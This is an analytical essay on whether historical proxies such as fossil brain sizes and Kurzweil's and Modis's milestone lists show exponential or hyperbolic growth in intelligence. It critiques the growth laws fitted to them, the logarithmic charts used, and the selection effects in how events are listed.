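# Historical evidence for exponential growth in intelligence

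## The claim and the growth curves behind it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that intelligence has been growing at an accelerating rate for hundreds of millions of years, and that the fast progress of machines continues that trend. They cite records of fossil animals' brain sizes, stone tools, estimated world output, the number of scientific papers, intelligence test scores, and computer speeds. Nobody can measure intelligence directly over such long spans, so each record relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The view matters for forecasting because anyone who accepts it will expect AI progress to keep accelerating and won't consider that unusual.

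The phrase "intelligence explosion" originally referred to a future event. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965 or 1966. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. An earlier sketch by Good (1962) also predicts a future explosion. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at much greater expense one that matched a baby, and soon afterwards a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Only at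 that stage did Good expect "an explosive development in science".

### Tyler's case that the explosion began long ago

Tim Tyler disagrees about the date, arguing in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the explosion is already under way. He says Good was wrong to tie the concept to an ultraintelligent machine, because a runaway process needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. Tyler says one already exists, which he calls "the man-machine symbiosis". Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. Programs translate high-level languages into machine code, rearrange source code so that people can maintain it, and find errors. When Tyler started programming, he wrote everything in machine code, in 32K of memory, and spent much of his time on housekeeping that software now does.

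Tyler rejects as a fallacy the objection that people still design the machines and individual people are not getting any cleverer. He argues that the designers are networks of people working with machines, and that both the machines and the networks keep improving. He also doesn't expect a sudden jump when people stop taking part in the design. He expects programs to be writing most of the code by then, and people to withdraw gradually by reviewing it less and less often.

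He then traces the explosion back to the first brains, which let an animal evaluate an action in simulation before performing it. He says the process sped up when animals began to choose mates by intelligence, and again with non-genetic inheritance, with tools and with networks. As evidence, he cites fossil skulls of human ancestors and the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems have doubled about every fifteen million years.

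Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed a similar view more recently. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that the takeoff had started. He described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and placed it on "one smooth curve" of technological progress. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break at which machines overtake humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman's version begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

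The disagreement with Good is partly about terminology. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and Tyler's symbiosis falls within that range. But a feedback loop can exist for a very long time without producing explosive growth. To infer that intelligence grows exponentially from the fact that civilisation improves its own tools, Tyler needs data on how fast the improvement happens.

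### The argument in four steps

Neither Tyler nor Altman sets the historical argument out formally. In order, it runs like this:

1. Choose a proxy for intelligence that has left a long record, such as the volume of the largest brains.
2. Fit a growth law to the record, meaning an equation for how fast the proxy rises.
3. Claim that intelligence has followed the proxy, so that the same law covers both.
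4. Extend the curve beyond the present, to machines.

A critic can accept any one of these and reject the next. Tyler's own case is weakest where he moves from the proxy to intelligence. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now [Transcript]*, a synopsis of his essay, he defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into motor output so as to reach goals with limited resources. Brain volume is not the same as that skill, and he offers no measurement that connects the two. He also changes proxies, from the largest animal brains to hominid skulls to companies and the internet. Joining these into a single curve requires a way to convert between them, such as from brain volume to some measure of the internet, and Tyler does not give one.

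### Three growth laws

People use the word "exponential" loosely in this debate, so exact definitions are useful. Let x be the proxy, t the time in years, and dx/dt the rate at which x is growing at time t.

Under linear growth, dx/dt = c. The gain is the same every year whatever the size of x, so x = x₀ + ct, where x₀ is the starting value. If x starts at 100 and c = 10, it doubles to 200 after ten years. The next doubling, to 400, takes twenty years.

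Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, so dx/dt = rx and x = x₀e^(rt). If x starts at 100 and r is 0.1 per year, x reaches about 165 after five years and 272 after ten. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, which is 6.9 years here however large x becomes.

Under hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with b above 0, so the percentage growth rate, ax^b, rises with x. If b = 1, a = 0.001 and x again starts at 100, x again gains 10 a year at first, and the solution is x = 1000/(10 − t). It reaches 200 at year 5, 400 at year 7.5 and 800 at year 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the endless series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to exactly 10. At year 10, the singular date, the denominator is zero and x is infinite.

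| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 7.5 | 175 | 212 | 400 |
| 8.75 | 187.5 | 240 | 800 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

Futurists borrowed the term "singularity" from mathematics. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that mathematicians use the term when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. An exponential gets very large, but its value and growth rate are finite on every date.

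Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of these AI researchers, which halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series is over by the end of year four.

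The singular date depends heavily on b. Solving the hyperbolic equation gives a waiting time of 1/(bg) until the quantity becomes infinite, where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 10% a year, the wait is ten years if b = 1, twenty years if b = 0.5, and a century if b = 0.1. At b = 0 the equation gives ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Estimating a singular date from a historical record therefore requires a good estimate of b, but old records are rough.

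All three laws are cases of one equation, dx/dt = kx^p, with p equal to 0, 1 or something above 1. With p = ½, as Ord notes, x grows as the square of time, which curves upwards on a chart but is still slower than any exponential. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as it would be if a quantity grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever. So a shrinking doubling time does not by itself establish that a curve is hyperbolic.

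A logistic or S-shaped curve flattens as it nears a ceiling K, following dx/dt = rx − rx²/K. If x starts at 100, with r = 0.1 and a ceiling of 10,000, it reaches about 267 after ten years, against 272 for the pure exponential. Few historical records are accurate enough to show that difference. After sixty years the exponential has passed 40,000 and the logistic is near 8,000. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He says defenders of hyperbolic models claim only that the curve fits well over some substantial stretch before a limit takes over. That is a reasonable claim about the past, but it doesn't show how much of the stretch remains.

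Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth from a chain reaction, and then predicts that "the existing accelerating trend will continue". Exponential growth accelerates in that each year's gain is bigger than the last, but its doubling time is fixed. Alongside the doubling time of fifteen million years for nervous systems, Tyler quotes Moravec's figure of a year or two for robot controllers. A single exponential can't have both doubling times, which differ by a factor of around ten million. Either the growth was much faster than exponential, or these are two separate processes and the second does not continue the first.

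Altman's smooth curve has a different problem, because a pure exponential has no point of takeoff. He writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true of an exponential because it has the same shape at every point. A chart redrawn from a later date, with the vertical axis rescaled, would look identical. If a takeoff has started, something other than the smooth curve has to mark the start.

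### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

Most of the evidence comes as charts with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

A semi-log plot has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis. Taking logarithms of the exponential solution gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. A straight line therefore means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On the same plot, linear growth flattens over time, while hyperbolic growth curves upwards and becomes vertical at the singular date.

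A straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, means a power law, in which multiplying the horizontal quantity by a given factor always multiplies the vertical quantity by a corresponding factor. What this implies about growth depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In the hyperbolic example, x is 100 at ten years before the singular date, 1,000 at one year before and 10,000 at a tenth of a year before. Plotted against the time remaining, those points fall on a straight line with slope −1/b, which here is −1. The line is straight only if time is counted back from the singular date. If x rises along a straight line on a chart that counts years before the present, the singular date is in effect the day the chart was drawn.

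Another log-log plot, of the yearly gain dx/dt against x, is more informative because the slope of the line is the exponent p in the general equation. A slope of 0 means linear growth, 1 means exponential growth, and anything above 1 means hyperbolic growth, provided the line is straight and would stay straight.

Logarithmic axes also make fits look better than they are. On an axis that covers ten orders of magnitude, a point that is off by a factor of two sits only 3% of the chart's height from the line.

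### When "twice as intelligent" means something

So far x has been a proxy for intelligence, such as brain volume, which can clearly double. It is less clear whether intelligence itself can. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the standard treatment of such questions, classifies scales by which transformations of their numbers preserve what the numbers mean.

On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none of the thing, and the only allowed change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in going from inches to feet, which preserves doubling. On an interval scale, zero is a convention, so whether one value is double another depends on the units. Twenty degrees Celsius is numerically twice ten, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only a ranking, and any relabelling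 that keeps the order is allowed. Stevens put intelligence in this last group. He wrote that psychologists usefully assess it on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. He was fairly tolerant of averaging such scores, since the results are often fruitful. But an average requires only equal intervals, while a doubling time requires a true zero, and by his rules logarithms are proper only on ratio scales.

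If only the ranking in a measure of intelligence is real, the historical record can't show that intelligence grew exponentially. Suppose the measure reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods, which is exponential growth. Someone else could label the same four states 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes the growth linear, or 1, 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, which makes it faster than exponential.

Ord discusses a real example from chess. Players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its Elo rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and Ord sees no clear answer as to which description is right. In general, if A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA,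 then B = log A grows linearly, with dB/dt = k.

The date of a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than exponential growth does. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, so taking logarithms cannot remove the singularity. Switching to a scale with a maximum value can remove it. In Ord's example, a system's average time between failures rises to infinity, but its reliability only reaches 100% on the same date.

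Brain volumes, dollars and counts of papers have true zeros, so it is meaningful to say that any of them "doubled every so many years." The same statement applies to intelligence only if intelligence is proportional to the proxy or to a fixed power of it. If intelligence is instead proportional to the logarithm of brain volume, then it grew linearly while brains grew exponentially. Some people do read the same history as linear, including the AI researcher François Chollet. He argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that science has advanced at a steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

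## Charts of major events from the origin of life to the computer

The longest record in this debate is Ray Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", published in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its proxy for intelligence is how quickly major events follow one another, rather than brain volume or computer speed. Kurzweil takes a faster pace as a sign of growing order and complexity, and he treats human intelligence and then machine intelligence as late stages of that growth.

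### How Kurzweil built the chart

Each event is a point on the chart, with its age in years before the present on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. The first point, at the top left, is the origin of life, which came two billion years before complex cells. The last, at the bottom right, is the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points in between include the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), mammals, upright walking, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing, printing, the industrial revolution and the telephone. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down to the right, so the more recent the event, the shorter the time until the next one.

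Kurzweil chose these events himself and expected readers to object. He argues that the line does not depend on his selection and supports this with a second chart that overlays fifteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter more, but the trend is the same. A third chart uses the "canonical milestones" of Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected most of these lists for two articles in 2002 and 2003. Modis sorted their entries into 28 clusters of identical or related events and gave each cluster one date.

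### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil attributes the pattern to a feedback loop he calls the law of accelerating returns, also the title of his 2001 essay. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he says that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which speed up the next stage. DNA kept a record of what had worked, which let evolution build brains. Brains, together with hands, produced technology. People now use each generation of technology to make the next, which is the same loop as Tyler's man-machine symbiosis.

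The 2005 book quantifies the law as a doubling every decade of the "paradigm-shift rate", roughly the number of major innovations per unit of time. On that basis, the twentieth century contained about 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The next 20 years of progress would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. The twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil agrees that unaided humans could not keep up with this, but he expects machines to be doing the innovating by then.

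*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, still gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his description of 2045 as the time when "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) points out that the 2045 date depends heavily on the growth of computing power. The chart contributes less to that date, and Kurzweil uses it to show that computers belong to a much older trend.

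A doubling every decade doesn't fit the chart, though. The wait between events shrinks from two billion years to fourteen, a factor of about 140 million, which is 27 doublings of the rate. At one doubling per decade, that would have taken 270 years, but on the chart it took about four billion. If the chart is right, the growth was faster than exponential.

### Korotayev's equation

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-run history, worked out which curve does fit the milestones. He could not trace the data behind Kurzweil's own list, so he used Modis's milestones, because Modis had published all the dates. Kurzweil's version of Modis's list has 27 milestones and leaves out the Big Bang.

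Korotayev first inverted the gaps, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done in 2003 with a list of his own. A wait of 50 years becomes a rate of 1/50 of an event per year. He then looked for the hyperbola that came closest to the points, trying different singular dates. The best fit was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where y is the number of events per year and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that he drops it. What remains is the hyperbolic law with b = 1. The equation gives about one event per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around 29 CE, and one per century around 1829.

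Korotayev then ran the same fit on Panov's list.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 20 |
| Constant | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singular date | 2029 | 2027 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 99.89% | 99.91% |

An exponential fits Modis's milestones much worse than a hyperbola does, so Kurzweil is wrong to call the trend in his own data exponential. Korotayev finds this odd because Kurzweil draws the curve y = 1/x a few pages after the chart, to illustrate a mathematical singularity, but never connects the two. Kurzweil, however, writes that growth rates will stay finite and that the break will merely look like a singularity to people living now.

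Korotayev, who published the closest fit to Kurzweil's milestones, also disagrees with him about what happens next and draws nearly the opposite forecast from that fit. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029, and reads the date as a sign that the trend is near its inflection point, after which the pace of change will fall. He compares this to world population, which followed a hyperbola with a singular date of 2027 until the early 1970s and has since fallen below that curve. He thinks the overall pace of change has also begun to slow already. Panov, whose own method put the singular date at 2004, soon turned to studying a slowdown in science and technology.

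### A list that always ends in the present

Both forecasts assume that the line reflects something that happened in the world. But the way people draw up lists could produce it too.

Suppose a chronicler writing in 2000 picks four major events that are 81, 27, 9 and 3 years old. Another chronicler, writing in 1900, picks four events with the same ages.

| Age of event | Gap to next event | Gap as share of age | Chronicler of 2000 | Chronicler of 1900 |
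|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 54 | 2/3 | 1919 | 1819 |
| 27 | 18 | 2/3 | 1973 | 1873 |
| 9 | 6 | 2/3 | 1991 | 1891 |
| 3 | | | 1997 | 1897 |

Every gap is two thirds of the event's age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(2/3), which is a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

The singular date comes from extending the pattern. Each gap is a third of the one before, so the next gaps would be 2 years, then 2/3, then 2/9, and the infinite series adds up to 3 years. Counting from 1997, that gives 2000. The chronicler of 1900 does the same calculation and gets 1900. Whenever each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age, the remaining gaps add up to exactly that age, so the series ends on the date of writing. In Korotayev's notation, the first chronicler finds y = 1.5/(2000 − t) and the second finds y = 1.5/(1900 − t), both with a perfect fit.

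The true rate of change did not affect any of this. Suppose something equally important happened every year. The first chronicler would then have left out 53 events between 1919 and 1973, 17 between 1973 and 1991, and five between 1991 and 1997, and the chart would look the same.

The axes contribute to the pattern even when the chronicler has no such habit. The next event on a list has already happened, so the gap between an event and the next can never be longer than the event's age, and the area above the diagonal is empty on every chart of this kind. A point far below the diagonal would be a very old event with another close behind it, such as two innovations fourteen years apart in the age of the trilobites. Nobody would list such a pair or be able to date it that precisely. Panov places the Cambrian explosion between 590 and 510 million years ago, a range longer than the whole history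 of primates on Modis's dating.

Modis's real milestones follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. Their ages run from ten billion years down to five years. Every gap is between about a third and nine tenths of the event's age, and the median is almost exactly half. (Korotayev's constant of 2.054 is the reciprocal of this share, since 1/2.054 is 0.49.) Panov estimates that each phase on his list is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, compared with the chronicler's factor of 3. This pattern makes the R² of 0.999 less impressive, because the gaps typically differ from a constant share by about 25%, which is tiny on an axis that covers eight orders of magnitude.

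The spacing also depends on how events are grouped into milestones. Modis's fifth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles under a single date, 430 million years ago, although these developments span more than 200 million years. The twentieth century has three milestones: one for modern physics, radio and the aeroplane, one for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and one for the Internet and the human genome.

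Change may still have accelerated. A process that really was hyperbolic, with a singularity near the present, would also produce a straight line.

### Redrawing the chart and extending it

The two explanations predict different things for other charts. If the acceleration is real, the singular date should be the same no matter who draws the chart or when. If the line comes from how people choose events, the date should depend on who drew the chart and when.

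One way to check is to redraw the chart from an earlier date, using lists made by people who did not know what came next. Cutting Modis's list off at 1900 isn't enough, because somebody in 2000 would still have chosen the older entries. Korotayev mentions that the American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate such a date from human history in 1909. One version gave 1921, only twelve years later, and the other gave 2025. The first is about what the artefact would produce and the second is close to Korotayev's own result, so Adams's calculation doesn't give either side much support.

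The other way is to extend the chart past its last event. The blogger Kevin Drum did this in 2005, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. He accepted most of Kurzweil's thesis but complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still 40 years away.

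Kurzweil answered by email that "it is not valid to extend the line" on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because an axis that counts years before the present can't go into the future. He said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. In his view, extrapolations should use a linear time axis, as he had done elsewhere for the time communication technologies took to reach mass use.

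He is right about the axis, and this is an important concession because it means nobody can read a forecast off his best-known chart. But his remedy doesn't support exponential growth. When Korotayev put Modis's milestones on an ordinary time axis, they curved upwards towards a singular date. The reply also doesn't address the oddity Drum found, which is that the line reaches a gap of one week when events are a couple of weeks old. The same would be true of a chart drawn in 1905.

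Taken literally, Korotayev's equation predicts that after the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, the next milestones should have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds only one, the emergence of AI in 2023, which leaves a gap of 28 years instead of the predicted 17. A defender of the hyperbola could reply that Modis missed a milestone, perhaps the smartphone, and there is no rule for deciding who is right.

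The new milestone also shows how little evidence supports the date of 2029. With the constant held at 2.054, each gap implies a different singular date. The gap after the industrial revolution gives 2032, the one after modern physics gives 2003, and the one after the transistor gives 2042. If AI is added to the list, the gap after the Internet gives 2052. The ancient events can't settle which date is right, because a shift of 30 years is negligible for an event two million years old. The fit's singular date therefore depends on a handful of recent entries. Adding AI moved the date later, as it would if the line were an artefact, but one extra point is weak evidence when the scatter is this wide.

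### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis supplied the milestones and became one of the sharpest critics of how Kurzweil used them. *The Singularity Myth* argues that Kurzweil, who criticises people for extending straight lines on ordinary graph paper, makes the same mistake by extending them on logarithmic paper. According to Modis, every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic curve, so the useful question is how far the growth is from its ceiling.

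In 2006 he made two rough estimates of when new milestones would arrive. If exponential growth continued until it was halfway to a plausible ceiling, the first would come in about 2008, and by 2020 they would arrive every six months. Under his own S-curve, growth would start slowing immediately and the first would come in 2033. Compared with the date he later gave for AI, the first estimate was about fifteen years too early and the second ten years too late.

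His alternative has the same weakness as the chart. He measures the complexity that a milestone adds by assuming that all milestones are equally important and dividing by the time to the next one:

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is a constant for importance and ΔT is the gap. Complexity defined in this way is just the gap inverted. To say that it has risen is to say again that the entries on the list get closer together. His 2025 paper fits a bell-shaped curve to these values for 13 milestones since the domestication of fire, with an R² of 0.985, and concludes that complexity is now at its peak and about to decline. It puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. Korotayev's hyperbola and Modis's bell therefore both fit closely, on overlapping data, although one goes to infinity and the other turns down. Modis himself warned in 2006 that a high R² does not show that a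 curve is the right one.

### Memory and the distant past

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades. His essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) measures the pattern in human lifetimes of 80 years, counted back from a point of convergence he calls Ω. Writing appeared 64 lifetimes before Ω, printing appeared in China 16 lifetimes before, and the Cold War ended half a lifetime before. Each interval in the series is half as long as the previous one, and Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about 10%.

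Schmidhuber then suggests that his own pattern may be an illusion. Perhaps people and their societies' history books give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. A book might spend one chapter on the last ten years, one on the hundred before that and one on the thousand before those. Anyone who listed the main event from each chapter would then find the same pattern. He adds that this might be why every age has had prophets who thought the end was near.

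Research on memory makes the idea plausible. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) describes models of memory, with some support from psychology and neuroscience, in which the ability to tell past events apart gets worse in direct proportion to how long ago they happened. Such a memory needs only a little more space to hold ten times as much history. It also matches the chronicler's rule that the smallest gap one can notice is a fixed share of the event's age. But the research concerns individual memory and machine learning, and nobody has shown that historians or palaeontologists work the same way.

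Modis raised the same doubt about his own data in a 2012 book chapter, which he says he published over the editor's vehement objections. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole exponential pattern. By 2025 he was less worried. He now argues that people don't forget the greatest milestones, and that the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onwards, largely determine his fit. Anyone is unlikely to have overlooked a milestone that important in those five centuries.

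That is a fair answer about forgetting, but it does not deal with ranking. Modis's method requires the Internet to be as important as the invention of agriculture, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge that 30 years after the first and 11,000 years after the second.

### How independent the lists were

The best argument for the chart is that different people's lists of major events agree. If the line came from one author's quirks, other authors' lists should have produced different lines.

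Kurzweil's fifteen lists are weaker support than they seem. Modis, who gathered the data, says he tried to find independent sources and "did not succeed very well". Of his fourteen lists, one came without dates, so he added them himself, and another was his own guesses. He says the other twelve heavily influenced both. One of those twelve was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list came with dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the present, and most of the others covered just the compiler's own field. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. Modis's 2025 update is no better in this respect. ChatGPT supplied 25 of its 128 milestones, and Modis sorted them into time bins that get wider further back in time, which builds wider spacing into the older part of the list.

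Modis and Panov make a much stronger pair. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and both told Korotayev that they had not known of each other's work. Korotayev compared their bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis used only works in English. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were Russian works, nine were translations of Western works, and three were Western works in English. Their lists also differ a good deal. Only one entry, the origin of life four billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date on both. Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about how each man chose and dated his milestones, and he began to take the lists seriously only when he got almost the same equation from both.

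This rules out copying and makes a shared factual error unlikely. But both men were writing at the start of the twenty-first century. If each spaced his entries roughly in proportion to their age, then whatever events they picked, both would get a straight line, an exponent close to 1, and a singular date not far from the time of writing. Their constants, 2.1 and 1.9 after rounding, would show only how finely each had divided the past. Panov's entries are also largely standard textbook divisions, such as the Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Acheulean, the Neolithic, the Middle Ages, and the industrial revolution. Geologists and historians had drawn those boundaries long before him, and they too were looking back from the modern age.

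A defender could argue that the two men took different samples of one real acceleration, and the lists don't rule that out. Korotayev doesn't rely on the match between the singularity dates, which he attributes mostly to coincidence. Agreement between the lists would be much stronger evidence of acceleration if one had been written in 1500.

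## The largest animal brains over 550 million years

Fossil skulls avoid some of the problems with lists of milestones, because anyone can measure the volume of a braincase, whatever they think of the animal's importance. Tyler relied on this record when he traced the intelligence explosion back to the first brains. But someone still has to choose which skulls to plot and allow for the fact that big animals have big brains.

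### Correcting for body size

Cows are no smarter than mice, although their brains are more than a hundred times bigger, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out. Much of the extra tissue seems to do routine work, such as monitoring a larger number of nerves. Harry Jerison, who studied the brains of fossil animals, corrected for this in 1973 with the formula

E = kP^(2/3)

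where E is brain weight and P is body weight, both in grams. For an average living mammal, k is about 0.12. An animal's encephalization quotient (EQ) is its actual brain weight divided by the weight the formula predicts for an average mammal of its size. For a person of 65 kg the prediction is 194 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 g, so the EQ is about 7. With typical weights, the mouse and the cow both come out near 0.5.

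An animal's score depends on the exponent, and some researchers prefer 3/4 to 2/3. If one animal is 1,000 times heavier than another, the 2/3 rule predicts a brain 100 times heavier and the 3/4 rule predicts one 178 times heavier. Switching from 2/3 to 3/4 therefore cuts the heavier animal's score by almost half relative to the lighter one's.

Whether EQ tracks intelligence is a separate question. In *Children of time* (2023), the Cambridge earth scientist Giovanni Mussini writes that measures of relative brain size correlate with tool use, social life, innovation and learning ability across distantly related animals. Jerison argued in *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization* that encephalization evolved in such an orderly way that biologists would have had to invent the idea of intelligence to explain it. He admitted that a century of research had produced no consensus on what animal intelligence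 is. Currie, Jelbert and colleagues are more doubtful, and write that the cognitive significance of differences in brain size "remains elusive". Even a strong correlation would not show that an animal with twice the EQ is twice as intelligent.

### Russell's scale from worms to people

Dale Russell, a dinosaur specialist at Canada's National Museum of Natural Sciences, made that assumption in a paper around 1980 for NASA, which was interested in how often intelligence might evolve on other planets. Russell used k as his measure, set the level of worms and insects at 1, and looked for the highest level known at various dates. His record has fifteen entries, from the first animals, 700 million years ago, through early fish, mammal-like reptiles, a large-brained dinosaur and a series of primates to *Homo sapiens*, at 354. A typical living mammal scores about 40, a level the record reaches 35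 million years ago.

Russell plotted the levels against age on logarithmic axes and found two straight lines that meet about 230 million years ago. He interpreted the bend as a slowdown. If the older trend had continued, animals would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. At the later rate, going from the level of worms to that of humans would have taken 20 billion years. He concluded from this that the origin of life is much more probable than the origin of higher intelligence.

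That figure of 20 billion years does not fit exponential growth at the rates Russell reports. Getting from 1 to 354 takes about 8.5 doublings, so if the later trend were exponential, each doubling would take 2.4 billion years. Yet Russell reports that the average level of mammals doubled in the last 45 million years and that of the human family in the last two million. At 45 million years per doubling, getting from 1 to 354 would take about 380 million years.

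His 20 billion years makes sense only as a power law in age:

level = (20,000 / age)^0.52

with age in millions of years before the present. At 20,000 million years the level is 1, and at a quarter of a million years, where he places *Homo sapiens*, it is 354. The level doubles whenever the age falls by a factor of 3.8. Starting 230 million years ago, the first doubling takes about 170 million years, and the next three take 45, 12 and 3 million. This is hyperbolic growth with its singular date fixed at the present, by the same choice of axis as on Kurzweil's chart.

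The apparent slowdown also comes from the choice of time axis. Russell's two lines put the level at the bend somewhere between 10 and 14. On an ordinary time axis, the level therefore doubled about every 120 to 140 million years before the bend and every 45 to 50 million years after it, so growth sped up. Growth would have slowed only if the level at the bend had been above 50, which is higher than that of a typical mammal today.

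Russell also projected the curve 900,000 years ahead. His axis, like Kurzweil's, could not go past the present, so he added 900,000 years to the age of every fossil and read the line again. He got a brain about three times the present size, and expected lifespans nearly twice as long and a wider pelvis to fit the larger head at birth. He called the projection crude. Its main defect is that the forecaster can move the singular date to any year. If the human family's brains instead kept doubling every two million years, they would be only 37% larger after 900,000 years.

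### Hanson's 34 million years and Moravec's 15 million

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson took two doubling times from Russell's later paper, *Exponential evolution* (1983). Since the Cambrian explosion about 550 million years ago, the highest relative brain size had doubled roughly every 50 million years, and the mass of the largest animal roughly every 70 million. Hanson combined the two rates to get a growth rate for the era before the human economy.

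Jerison's formula makes the step simple. Brain size is relative brain size multiplied by body mass to the power 2/3, so the doublings add up, with those of body mass counting for two thirds:

1/50 + (2/3)/70 = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295 ≈ 1/34

The left side is in doublings per million years, so the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, or about 16 times over 550 million years.

Hans Moravec gave a doubling time less than half as long. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he wrote that the mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram in the Cambrian to several kilograms now. He added that catastrophes had abruptly reversed this growth several times by killing off the largest animals, and that faster growth often followed.

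| | Hanson | Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | highest relative brain size × (largest body mass)^(2/3) | mass of the largest nervous system |
| Doubling time | 34 million years | 15 million years |
| Doublings in 550 million years | 16 | 37 |
| Total growth | about 75,000 times | about 100 billion times |
| Starting mass, if the largest today is 5 kg | about 70 milligrams | about 0.05 micrograms |

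The two men's figures for Cambrian brains differ by a factor of more than a million, and neither is a direct measurement of the largest brain over time.

Hanson's estimate multiplies the record for body mass, held by whales, by the record for encephalization quotient (EQ, brain size relative to that expected for body mass), held by humans. *Implications of Brain Evolution* (2022), which compares 58 species of cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) with 76 species of primates, finds the highest relative brain sizes among the smaller-bodied species of both groups. A 150-tonne blue whale with a human EQ would have a brain of about 240 kg, and no such animal has ever lived. Hanson's growth rate for body mass also looks too slow. Working back from that whale at one doubling every 70 million years gives a Cambrian animal of about 650 kg, and no known animal of that period was anywhere near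 as heavy.

Moravec measured a single quantity, the mass of nervous tissue, without correcting for body size. But his essay gives only a starting point, an end point and the time between them, which are consistent with any growth law. The starting point is also very uncertain. If the first large nervous systems weighed a thousand times more than he assumed, there were about 27 doublings instead of 37, and each took about 20 million years.

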